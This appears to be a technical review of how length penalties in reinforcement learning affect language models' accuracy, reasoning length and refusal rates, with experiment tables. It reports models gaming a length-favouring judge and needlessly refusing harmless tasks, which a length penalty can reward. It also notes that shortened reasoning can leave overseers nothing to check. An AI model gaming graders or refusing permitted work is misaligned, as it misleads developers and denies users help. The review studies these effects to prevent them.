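SWAP needs a known correct answer and has to recalculate that answer's probability after every step, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended conversation. Its measure of usefulness is also incomplete, because a check that finds no mistake may hardly change the answer's probability, yet the habit of checking could prevent errors on other problems. Penalising such steps could make the model less careful in a way that doesn't show in the current answer. SWAP also splits the reasoning into steps mainly by token count, so one step can contain both a useful idea and a repetition of it.

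*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets a length budget by selecting the passages of a response that contribute most, adding up their length and multiplying the total by a factor that shrinks during training. If the selection misses a necessary passage, the budget will be too small for that problem.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

A developer may want to shorten a model's reasoning to save computing power and reduce the user's wait, or shorten its final answer so that it takes less time to read. The shop's 40-word limit, for instance, applies only to the text a customer sees, so the model could reason at any length first.

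A penalty on the combined length of the reasoning and the answer mostly affects the reasoning, which usually contains most of the tokens. Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Deleting the whole answer would reduce the penalty by 0.02, while trimming the reasoning by 10% would reduce it by 0.05. The penalty would therefore do little to shorten a wordy answer. Penalising only the reasoning could lead the policy to move some of its working into the answer, while a penalty on only the answer could let the reasoning keep growing.

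Published length penalties differ in which text they cover. Beam's penalty covers only the final answer. SWAP assigns its penalty to reasoning steps. FrogNano counts tokens in the agent's reasoning, visible text and tool commands, but excludes the tools' output because the agent does not write it.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) penalizes the length of a model's diagnosis separately from the length of its whole response. The model, ARBITER, looks for bugs in competition programs and tries to find an input that makes each faulty program fail. Its reward falls by 0.05 if its written diagnosis exceeds 1,000 tokens, and can fall by 0.6 if its whole response is too long. The separate limit on the diagnosis is useful because the reward does not measure whether the diagnosis is correct, so no other term would discourage padding it.

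### Length control in Kimi and other 2026 models

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a length penalty and model merging to turn a model that reasons at length into one that reasons briefly. By the time of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot had found that models trained under strict token budgets often kept cutting their reasoning short when they were later allowed more tokens, even on complex problems.

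Its solution was Toggle, which alternates between two phases of training. In one phase, the reward ignores length, and the policy can use the maximum number of tokens. In the other, the reward is:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar r < a \text{ or } L \le b(x) \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average accuracy on problem $x$, $a$ is a threshold, and $b(x)$ is the problem's budget. A correct answer that exceeds the budget earns nothing, but only if the policy already solves that problem often enough. At the start of training, Moonshot sets each budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers and then never changes it. Unlike a comparison with the current group, a fixed budget does not tighten as answers get shorter.

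The threshold limits how much accuracy the policy can lose because of the budget. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the budget is 2,000 tokens. A policy that uses the careful style is right 90% of the time, so the budget applies and training favours the brief style. Once average accuracy falls below 70%, the budget no longer applies and training favours the careful style again. The policy could still lose up to about 20 points of accuracy on such problems during the budgeted phase, but it may recover them during the unrestricted phase.

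Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reports that it shortened output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* also lists a budget-control reward in K2.5's training. K2.5 still averaged about 25,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME exam, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking and 15,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about a point lower than K2.5.

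Deng and colleagues based ARBITER's main length penalty on Moonshot's work. It applies only if three conditions hold:

- The rollout earned at least 0.9 before the penalty.
- At least a quarter of the group shares the highest reward.
- The rollout is longer than three-quarters of those top-scoring rollouts.

The first two conditions exempt failed attempts and rare successes on difficult problems from the penalty. A penalised rollout keeps a reward of at least 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 that ARBITER can earn for rejecting a faulty program without finding an input that breaks it. Finding such an input therefore always earns a higher reward, even in an overlong response.

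Deng and colleagues also turn the penalty on and off during training. When they left it on continuously in a comparison run, the model spent fewer turns investigating each program, and the share of faulty programs it broke fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. This supports Moonshot's decision to alternate, although the evidence is a single run on one task.

Moonshot trained its later model, *Kimi K3* (2026), with RL at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Kimi (2026), it launched with maximum effort as the default, with low and high settings to follow. Effort levels are a coarser form of the user-set budget. They let a user ask for less reasoning on a simple request without guessing how many tokens it needs.

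## What length penalties do to token use and answer quality

Length penalties have halved a model's token use with no loss of accuracy in some experiments, but reduced the number of correct answers by a third in others. The outcome depends heavily on how much unnecessary text the model wrote before the penalty, and on whether the reward gained by shortening an answer outweighs the added risk of a mistake.

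### Savings at little or no cost

Li and colleagues compared SWAP, their step-level penalty, with simpler designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained the model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
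| Correctness reward, penalty on the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and step rewards, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with a penalty spread evenly over the steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, with larger penalties on less useful steps (SWAP) | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The whole-response penalty nearly halved the length of the model's output without lowering its average accuracy. SWAP saved more tokens and raised accuracy by four points, but little of that gain came from its length penalty. The bonus for steps that make the correct answer more likely had already raised accuracy to 45.7% without a length penalty. Concentrating the penalty on less useful steps used 21% fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, with about the same accuracy.

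The comparison has no run with a correctness reward alone, so it can't show how much the whole-response penalty reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues included such a run for Qwen3-14B, on five benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised that model's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4% and used 6,975 tokens per answer. SWAP reached 77.6% with 4,324 tokens. Ordinary GRPO could therefore account for nearly all of the accuracy gain, while SWAP cut the token count by a further 38%.

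Li and colleagues also checked whether the steps that SWAP penalises most are dispensable. They took 570 correct solutions, deleted one late step from each and had the model finish the solution again. Deleting a step with a high usefulness score lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 points for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring step. These results support the scores, although the test left out solutions with wrong answers.

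Savings can be much larger when the task needs only a short answer. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether a short story contains a plot hole. RL without a length penalty raised accuracy from 57.3% to 88.7% and cut the average output from 400 tokens to 115. With a linear penalty, the model averaged 17 tokens and 91.9% accuracy. The penalty could never exceed half a point, so a complete correct answer always received a higher reward than a wrong one.

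The accuracy gain amounts to about two stories in a test set of only about 62. The reduction in tokens is too large to be chance, but the dataset may partly explain it. Language models had inserted the plot holes into existing stories, so the trained model may have learned to spot signs of the editing without working through the plot. Gurung and colleagues did not test this. They expect a length penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

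### Better accuracy at moderate length

Shorter reasoning is sometimes more accurate than longer reasoning. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly, changing only the method or strength of length control, and compared accuracy with average output length. On the 2024 AIME exam, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% without a penalty and used more than 12,000 tokens per answer. With a penalty that was stronger on problems the model usually solved, it scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens. Shortening the answers further reduced accuracy.

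A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same rise and fall in mathematics under three different penalties, and in coding under the one penalty tried. Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for this model. The pattern remained when they doubled the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so long answers were not failing merely because the limit cut them off. It also remained when they compared the models after equal computing time, which gave those with short answers more training steps.

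To find out what was going wrong, Nohara and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each problem and identified the most common one. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems. But beyond a certain length, more of the sampled answers differed from it, which eventually outweighed the improvement.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose two policies each answer ten problems many times:

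| Policy | Problems it can solve | Correct samples on those problems | Overall accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 5 of 10 | 90% | 45% | 5 of 10 |
| Long reasoning | 7 of 10 | 60% | 42% | 7 of 10 |

The best length depends on how the developer will use the model. The short policy does slightly better when a user receives one answer, while the long policy does better when a developer samples many answers and takes a majority vote, though the developer then pays for every sample. The analysis does not explain why longer reasoning makes individual samples vary more.

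Moderate length did not always help. Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a length penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. On the 2025 AIME exam, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5% as its answers grew longer, with no sign of a peak. The length that worked best on the 2024 exam was therefore less accurate on the 2025 exam than longer answers were. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems were hard enough for the model to need more reasoning. Chance may also contribute, since each exam has only 30 problems and the 5.2-point gain in 2024 amounts to fewer than two of them.

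### When the penalty removes needed reasoning

The clearest failure of a length penalty occurred in a small model whose answers had little to cut. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows the change after 50 training steps.

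| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 | 29.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 | 39.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 | 17.7 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 | 16.6 |

Training raised the average reward on GSM8K. The original model would have earned 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 and the trained model 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the token penalty fell by more than accuracy did. The two would have tied at a penalty of about 0.0037 per token, so a penalty somewhat lower than the one used would have favoured the original, more accurate style.

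Xie and colleagues tested one penalty strength on one small model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that penalising the length of written reasoning is not enough to make it efficient. The model's solutions averaged only 78 tokens to begin with, compared with almost 10,000 for the DeepSeek model whose output Li and colleagues shortened. The experiment does show that a badly chosen penalty strength can quickly reduce accuracy, which had dropped to 41.6% on GSM8K after 30 steps.

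A penalty can also appear to work for a while before it fails. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from activity such as clicks and purchases. The RecGPT-Mobile team trained the same starting model with several rewards. The quality measure combines a judge model's score, how well the prediction matches the shopper's real search, and how well the recorded activity supports it. Invalid outputs include empty predictions and ones that name unsupported products.

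| Reward | Quality | Invalid outputs | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality, with an ungated length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quality, with a penalty only on good predictions over a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| The team's full method | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

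Partway through training, the model with the ungated penalty had a quality score of 72.8% and a median of six reasoning tokens. A developer who stopped there could have reported a tenfold reduction in reasoning tokens with a quality loss of less than half a point. With further training, the model almost stopped writing reasoning, and its quality fell below the starting model's.

Limiting the penalty to good predictions prevented the collapse. The full method also sets a separate budget for each shopper and adjusts the penalty's strength during training. It multiplies quality by a length discount, so brevity cannot make up for a poor prediction. The same judge contributed to the reward and the final scores, which may inflate the best results. This overlap is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the failed policy scored badly with the same judge used in its training.

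### When nothing limits length

Leaving length out of the reward also causes problems if the grader favours long answers. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. An 8-billion-parameter judge model passed a set of instructions only if it found no critical failure, such as a missing step that would stop the user from reaching the goal. A second reward favoured answers close in length to the reference answers, which averaged 97 tokens.

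| Model | Score before RL | With the length reward | Without the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% (98 tokens) | 54.4% (130 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% (97 tokens) | 67.0% (149 tokens) |

Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT-5, which scored 68.0% on the same test. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra gains to gaming the judge. In early experiments, they had found that rewriting instructions to be longer could raise the score even when they tried to add no information.

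Their statistical analysis of seven other models supports this. After controlling for subject and number of steps, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing. The Qwen3-8B answers written without the length reward were 53 points longer than those written with it. At that rate, the extra length would raise the score from 48.6% to about 68%, close to the 67.0% the model scored without the reward, so length alone could account for the whole difference.

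The extra words weren't necessarily padding. Longer instructions have room for details such as a cooking time or temperature, and leaving one out can count as a critical failure. Chang and colleagues rescored only the length-controlled models with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the new scores confirmed gains of eight to nine points for the two Qwen models. Nobody has reported human ratings of the longer answers, which would show how much of their advantage was real.

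### What an average can hide

A length penalty can make a model worse at hard problems without changing its average accuracy. Suppose 90% of a product's questions are easy. The penalty raises accuracy on those from 95% to 96%, perhaps because the model stops revising answers that were already right, and lowers accuracy on the hard ones from 40% to 31%. Overall accuracy is 89.5% both before and after.

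One design that Li and colleagues tested shows a milder version of this. A fixed penalty for each reasoning step cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output to 2,930 tokens, and its average accuracy was 42.7%, slightly above the untrained model's. But its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.2% on the 2024 AIME exam and from 23.3% to 20.6% on the 2025 exam. These losses are small enough to be noise. The comparison with the evenly spread penalty is more convincing, because the model trained with the fixed penalty scored 7.7 and 4.8 points lower on the two exams but less than a point lower on the science and coding tests.

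A separate test of the shopping model gives a reason to expect such losses. The RecGPT-Mobile team gave the model a written rationale, with the answer masked, and measured how closely the predicted search matched the real one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rationale improved the match by 0.023 when the shopper's activity pointed directly to the next search, and by 0.087 when it suggested several possible needs. Removing reasoning would therefore do little harm in the obvious cases, and those cases could make up most of an average.

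Length penalties sometimes reduce accuracy on easy problems rather than hard ones. The whole-response penalty in Li and colleagues' first comparison left average accuracy almost unchanged, but it lowered the score on MATH-500, the easiest of their mathematics tests, from 83.4% to 79.5%. The 2024 AIME score rose by three points. One possible cause is that GRPO magnifies a small length penalty when every answer in a group is correct, which happens most often on easy problems. Developers therefore need to check accuracy at each level of difficulty.

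### Completeness, factual support and visible reasoning

An accurate answer can still leave out something the user needs. Chang and colleagues asked models to write each step as one concise sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned flat but left out the 30-day wait that gives the co-owners time to buy the share. Another answer described glazing nuts in a slow cooker without giving the cooking times or saying when the lid should be on. A length penalty could encourage similar omissions, although these examples came from prompt instructions rather than training with a length penalty.

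The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* has the closest evidence on factual support. A judge scored how well each prediction was expressed, whether the shopper's activity supported it, and whether it made sense after earlier purchases. Compared with training on quality alone, the ungated length penalty raised the expression score from 0.764 to 0.806 but lowered the support score from 0.762 to 0.388 and the logic score from 0.744 to 0.398. The short predictions still looked like plausible searches, so a grader that rewarded fluent wording would have missed the drops in support and logic.

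These scores measure whether a prediction fits the input, which is narrower than factual accuracy. None of the six sets of experiments measured how often a length penalty leads to false statements in ordinary written answers. A penalty could make false statements less common, because shorter answers make fewer claims, or more common, because shorter answers may omit qualifications needed to make those claims true.

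Length pressure can also remove the text a person would need to check how a model reached its answer. The plot-hole model's 17 tokens leave room for little more than a verdict. Its high accuracy shows that it didn't need to write more, but a reader who disagreed with the verdict would have almost nothing to examine.

A short trace that remains may not be informative either. At one stage of the ungated run, the shopping model wrote a single token before its prediction. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11.1 points, but replacing it with a shuffled one changed quality by only 0.2. Quality depended on having a token there to mark the start of the prediction, but hardly on which token it was, so reading it would not have shown why the model chose that search.

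The main method in *Selective Latent Thinking* replaces predictable stretches of reasoning with internal vectors and keeps exact numbers as text. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the intermediate reasoning less visible. They and the other researchers measured reasoning length and answer quality, but did not test whether a person or a monitoring program would miss more mistakes or misconduct when reading the shortened version. Li and colleagues' deletion test does not settle this, because a sentence that contributes nothing to the answer may still help a reader follow the argument.

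### From small models to frontier models

The mathematics experiments described here used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. SWAP's savings fell only modestly as model size increased. Compared with the untrained models, it cut token use by 56% at 1.5 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 48% at 14 billion. Accuracy rose by about four points for the smallest model and just under two for the larger ones.

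Length penalties may affect larger models differently. A stronger model may stay consistent through longer reasoning, in which case its accuracy would peak at a greater length or not at all. People also give frontier models harder problems, and the 2025 AIME results suggest that longer reasoning keeps helping when a problem is hard for the model. Developers may also have already trained a frontier model to be brief, leaving less redundant text for another penalty to remove.

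The closest evidence from a much larger model comes from Moonshot, which used Toggle to cut Kimi K2 Thinking's token use by 25–30%, about half of SWAP's reduction. This suggests that a developer should test several penalty strengths on a frontier model before counting on a 50% cut. It does not show that large models have less to cut, because the two methods differ.

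## Training refusal, helpfulness, format and length together

A length penalty that reduces accuracy in mathematics only slightly could still change how often a model refuses, because a refusal is one of the shortest responses it can give. The objective in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* combines all four goals and illustrates how this could happen. MOSAIC, the paper's method, comes from Microsoft and trains agents that call software tools.

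### The MOSAIC objective

In each turn, the agent writes a plan and, if it chooses, a separate safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a special refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason. The reward is:

$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\left(0,\; \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

The alignment score, $r_{\text{align}}$, covers refusal and helpfulness together. GRPO samples four rollouts for each task, and GPT-4o judges all six pairs. A rollout gets 1 point for each win, 0.5 for each tie and 0 for each loss, for a total between 0 and 3. Under the judge's instructions, the agent should refuse a harmful task immediately, without attempting a safe version of it, and should never refuse a harmless task, even if its tools fail. The judge should favour helping in borderline cases. These rules exclude the safe partial answers that OpenAI's safe-completion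 training rewards.

The four alignment scores always add up to 6, so they show only how the rollouts rank within their group. Four needless refusals would get 1.5 each, and so would four excellent answers. The researchers chose comparisons because a judge that labels rollouts one at a time often gives the whole group the same label, which gives GRPO no training signal. But comparisons also produced many ties, and the share of tied pairs rose from about half to three-quarters over 80 training steps. When every pair in a group ties, only format and length can separate the rollouts.

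The format score ranges from 0 to 2 and depends on correct tags, nesting and tool calls. A refusal made through the refusal tool is a valid call, so it can earn the full 2 points. $L$ is the number of tokens in a turn.

The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others have both safe and unsafe solutions. Some contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the request or in a tool's output. The researchers relied on the judge instead of the dataset's own safety labels.

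### Results for four models

The table shows results before and after training. The refusal rates and token counts come from AgentHarm, a test that pairs each harmful task with a harmless one of similar complexity. The completion rates come from the harmless tasks in Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per turn, harmless tasks |
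|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% | 124 → 182 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% | 1,172 → 262 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% | 230 → 175 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% | not reported |

The effect depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, and its average harm score on harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 began as the most cautious model on harmless tasks and became much more useful, but prompt injections in the user's request succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. Qwen3-4B completed almost twice as many harmless tasks on one test but refused more harmless tasks on the other.

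Most of these figures come from single runs, which can mislead because the same objective can produce quite different balances of refusal and helpfulness by chance. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained six more times with identical settings, its refusal rate ranged from 75% to 94% on harmful tasks and from 8% to 31% on harmless ones. The run with the highest refusal rate on harmful tasks also had the highest on harmless ones, and the run with the lowest rate on harmful tasks also had the lowest on harmless ones.

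Removing the separate safety check lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful tasks to 59% and its over-refusal rate to 7%, an effect too large for chance to explain easily. Two changes to the judge had less certain effects. Refusal of harmful tasks was 79% and over-refusal 10% when the judge labelled rollouts one at a time, and 84% and 24% when the open model Kimi K2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge. All four figures are within the range of the repeated runs.

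Over-refusal can also appear without training. GPT-5 initially refused no tasks, but when the researchers gave it the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool, it refused 91% of the harmful tasks and 24% of the harmless ones.

### Why a length penalty can favour refusals

In the training data Kim and Kim used, stock refusal statements averaged 89 characters, and refusals with a rationale averaged 457. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 20 and 115 tokens. Doing a task usually takes far more, so a length penalty lowers a good answer's score more than a refusal's.

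A hypothetical group of four single-turn rollouts for a harmless task contains a careful answer, a refusal and two vague answers. The careful answer wins its comparisons with the other three. The refusal beats both vague answers, which tie with each other.

| Response | Tokens | Alignment | Format | Penalty | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
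| Needless refusal | 200 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | +1.35 | +0.47 |
| Vague answer | 300 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| Vague answer | 300 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.96 | −0.94 |

The refusal earns the highest reward, and GRPO reinforces it more than twice as strongly as the careful answer. Without the penalty, the careful answer has three times the refusal's advantage. With the penalty, the two would tie if the careful answer were 800 tokens long.

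A needless refusal can score 2.0 for alignment. In one published training group, the user asked for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. The best rollout found a research file, summarised it and scored 2.5. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two general answers written without looking anything up. The researchers acknowledge that this ranking is more cautious than their instructions to the judge. If the format scores were equal, a length penalty of more than half a point on the best rollout would have put the refusal first. A 600-token turn would just reach that penalty.

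Applying the length penalty only to successful responses can make training more stable, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), but it would not change the result in the invented example, because the refusal is too short to be penalised anyway. Capping the penalty would change the result. Unequal alignment scores are at least half a point apart, so a cap of 0.4 would keep the response with the higher alignment score ahead whenever the format scores are equal. In the example, the careful answer would earn 4.6 and the refusal 4.0. A brevity bonus given only to good answers would also avoid the problem.

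Whether length penalties cause over-refusal in practice is still unclear. The Microsoft researchers never trained a model without their length penalty. Of the three models with reported turn lengths, only Qwen3-4B started with turns long enough for the penalty to matter much. A turn of 1,172 tokens loses 1.9 points. Qwen3-4B's over-refusal rose by 10 points, compared with 2 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose turns averaged under 200 tokens. This difference fits the theory that length penalties cause over-refusal, but it is weak evidence because Qwen2.5-7B's repeated runs differed by as much as 23 points.

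In the closest other experiment, *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a safety reward and a penalty for missing a requested reasoning length. On 60 prompts designed to get past a model's defences, responses were safer when the models reasoned for longer. Shortening the reasoning could therefore increase harmful compliance as well. They did not test over-refusal. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) shortened Qwen3-32B's responses by 40% but measured only reasoning tasks. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a length penalty and compare the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal. None of these studies did this.

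### Adaptive Safe Context Learning

The objective in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (ASCL) has no length term, but it sets a similar price on refusing. Its reward has five parts:

$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

Here $R_s$ is the score for a safe response (1.5 on a harmful prompt, 0.5 on a sensitive one that the model should answer), and $R_c$ is the extra point for complying with a sensitive prompt. $P_r$ is the deduction for faulty lookups of the safety rules, $P_h$ is 0 for an invented lookup and 1 otherwise, and $P_f$ lowers the reward when the tool syntax is broken or part of the response is missing.

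With these numbers, whether refusing or answering earns more depends on $p$, the model's estimate of the probability that a prompt is harmful. Refusing earns $1.5p + 0.5(1-p)$ on average. A full answer earns $1.5(1-p)$ on average, assuming it is unsafe for a harmful prompt and safe for a sensitive one. Refusing earns more when $p$ is above 0.40. If a developer added a length penalty that reduced the reward for a full answer by 0.3 points more than the reward for a refusal, the threshold would fall to 0.28, and the reward would favor refusing more borderline requests.

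With ordinary GRPO, the model looked up rules more and more often. The ASCL researchers argue that common behaviour gets reinforced partly because it is common, since more rollouts contribute to its update. Their correction, Inverse Frequency Policy Optimization (IFPO), multiplies each advantage by a weight:

$$w_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{(G/N_i)^{\tau}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(G/N_j)^{\tau}},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

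$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $N_i$ is the number that made the same choice as rollout $i$ about whether to use the tool. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.5. If six of eight rollouts look up rules, those six each have a weight of 0.85 and the other two each have a weight of 1.46, unless the clipping limits exclude these values.

They also tried the alternative of subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the model looked up a rule for a sensitive prompt. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts. GRPO's normalisation probably magnified this small penalty, as it can with a small length penalty.

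The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model gave safe responses to 65.7% of harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of harmless ones.

| Training | Safe responses | Over-refusal | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 96.0% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 99.1% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the lookup penalty | 98.7% | 5.5% | 74.5% |
| SFT, then IFPO | 98.9% | 6.0% | 79.1% |

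RL with this reward removed most of the over-refusal that SFT had introduced. IFPO did not improve the balance between safety and over-refusal for this model, but it preserved general reasoning ability better than GRPO did. The safety results may be somewhat inflated, because versions of Qwen3Guard graded both the training and the tests. The sensitive training prompts also came from OR-Bench, and over-refusal fell most between SFT and IFPO on OR-Bench's hard prompts, from 47.2% to 6.0%. On XSTest, it fell from 13.6% to 7.6%.

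### When one goal improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how often training on several rewards improves the easy goals while a harder one gets worse. They compared nine existing ways of combining rewards, including weighted sums, Lagrange multipliers and the Tchebycheff rule. The table shows results for small Qwen2.5 models when the rewards started with equal weights. It leaves out declines in conciseness, which starts at its maximum by construction.

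| Task | Rewards | Goal that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Accuracy, clarity, conciseness | Accuracy: 0.50 at its peak, 0.36 at the end |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy, clarity, conciseness | None |
| Following constraints (IFEval) | Constraints met, helpfulness, conciseness | Helpfulness: down 0.04 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | Tests passed, conciseness | Tests passed: 0.565 to 0.424 |
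| News summaries (XSum) | Coverage, faithfulness, conciseness | Coverage: 0.241 to 0.054 |
| Safety prompts (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness, helpfulness, conciseness | None |

The clarity reward is mostly for format, requiring a boxed answer and visible steps. The conciseness reward is unusually aggressive. It gives 1 point to a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold falls as the model writes less. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and summaries from 44 to about 4. A summary this short can score well for faithfulness, because Lu and Jiang measure that by the share of its wording that matches a reference summary.

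A control run trained the same model on mathematical accuracy alone to test whether combining the goals had lowered accuracy. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 for the combined reward, and its answers averaged 505 tokens, compared with 113. This is good evidence that the added goals reduced accuracy, but it does not separate the effect of rewarding clarity from that of rewarding conciseness.

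Interference also depended heavily on the model. It occurred in 19 of 30 runs on MATH-500, including Lu and Jiang's own method, and 18 of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650.

Their explanation starts from the covariance between one goal's reward, $r_m$, and the combined score, $s$. For a small update of size $\eta$:

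$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y}(r_m, s)\big]$$

Training improves the score on a goal if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high total reward, and lowers it if they tend to have a low one. In the invented group with the careful answer and the refusal, suppose $r_m$ is 1 for a response that attempts the task and 0 for a refusal. The covariance of $r_m$ with the total reward is −0.125 without the length penalty and −0.22 with it. The rate of answering would fall in both cases because the refusal earns a higher total reward than the vague answers, but the push toward refusal is stronger with the penalty.

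The formula describes a single small step and poorly predicts the results of a whole run. Average covariance was positive for programs passing their tests and for summary coverage, yet both declined over the run. Lu and Jiang also offer a theory of why some models are more prone to interference, but it depends on quantities that take too much compute to calculate for modern models.

The proposed remedy, COVER, tracks a moving average of each goal's covariance with the update and raises the goal's weight whenever that average is below a target. It never lowers a weight. With the highest target tested on MATH-500, accuracy's share of the total weight rose from a third to 74%, and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435. Answers grew from 116 tokens to 189. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage, and on a 7-billion-parameter model only a low target reduced the loss reliably.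 It is best seen as a way to give a lagging goal more weight, with somewhat worse results on the others.

The safety experiment provides little evidence about refusals. The harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. It came from a classifier for toxic language, so politely worded instructions for making a weapon could score as harmless. The helpfulness score was a word count capped at 120, so a long refusal could get full marks on both scores. COVER still raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 70% of the total, because a score that hardly varies has almost no covariance with anything. If the safety grader were noisy, this much weight could magnify meaningless differences in its scores and encourage refusals.

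### Checks for a combined objective

These studies suggest an order of checks that starts with the cheapest:

1. Score handwritten responses with the full reward before training. Include a good answer, a safe partial answer and a stock refusal for both harmful and harmless requests. The good answer to a harmless request should still beat the refusal at the greatest length a hard request might need.
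2. Test the judge by reversing the order of some pairs. In one MOSAIC run, GPT-4o chose whichever rollout came first about 60% of the time. Randomising the order keeps this from favouring any one response on average, but it still adds noise.
3. Sample groups from the starting model and find out how often length or format is the only thing that differs, because GRPO magnifies small penalties in those groups.
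4. Run short trials with the hardest goal alone, and with the full objective minus its length term. The first shows what the combination costs, and the second shows whether the length penalty increases refusals.
5. During training, record each goal separately, and measure the length of answers and refusals separately too. Average length can fall because answers become shorter or because refusals become more common. Save intermediate versions as well: when Lu and Jiang trained a small Qwen2.5 model on all three mathematics rewards, accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40 of a 315-step run.
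6. Repeat the chosen configuration several times, and compare over-refusal and harmful compliance across the runs before crediting any change in the reward.
7. Test the finished model with a grader that took no part in training, on harmless prompts from a different source.
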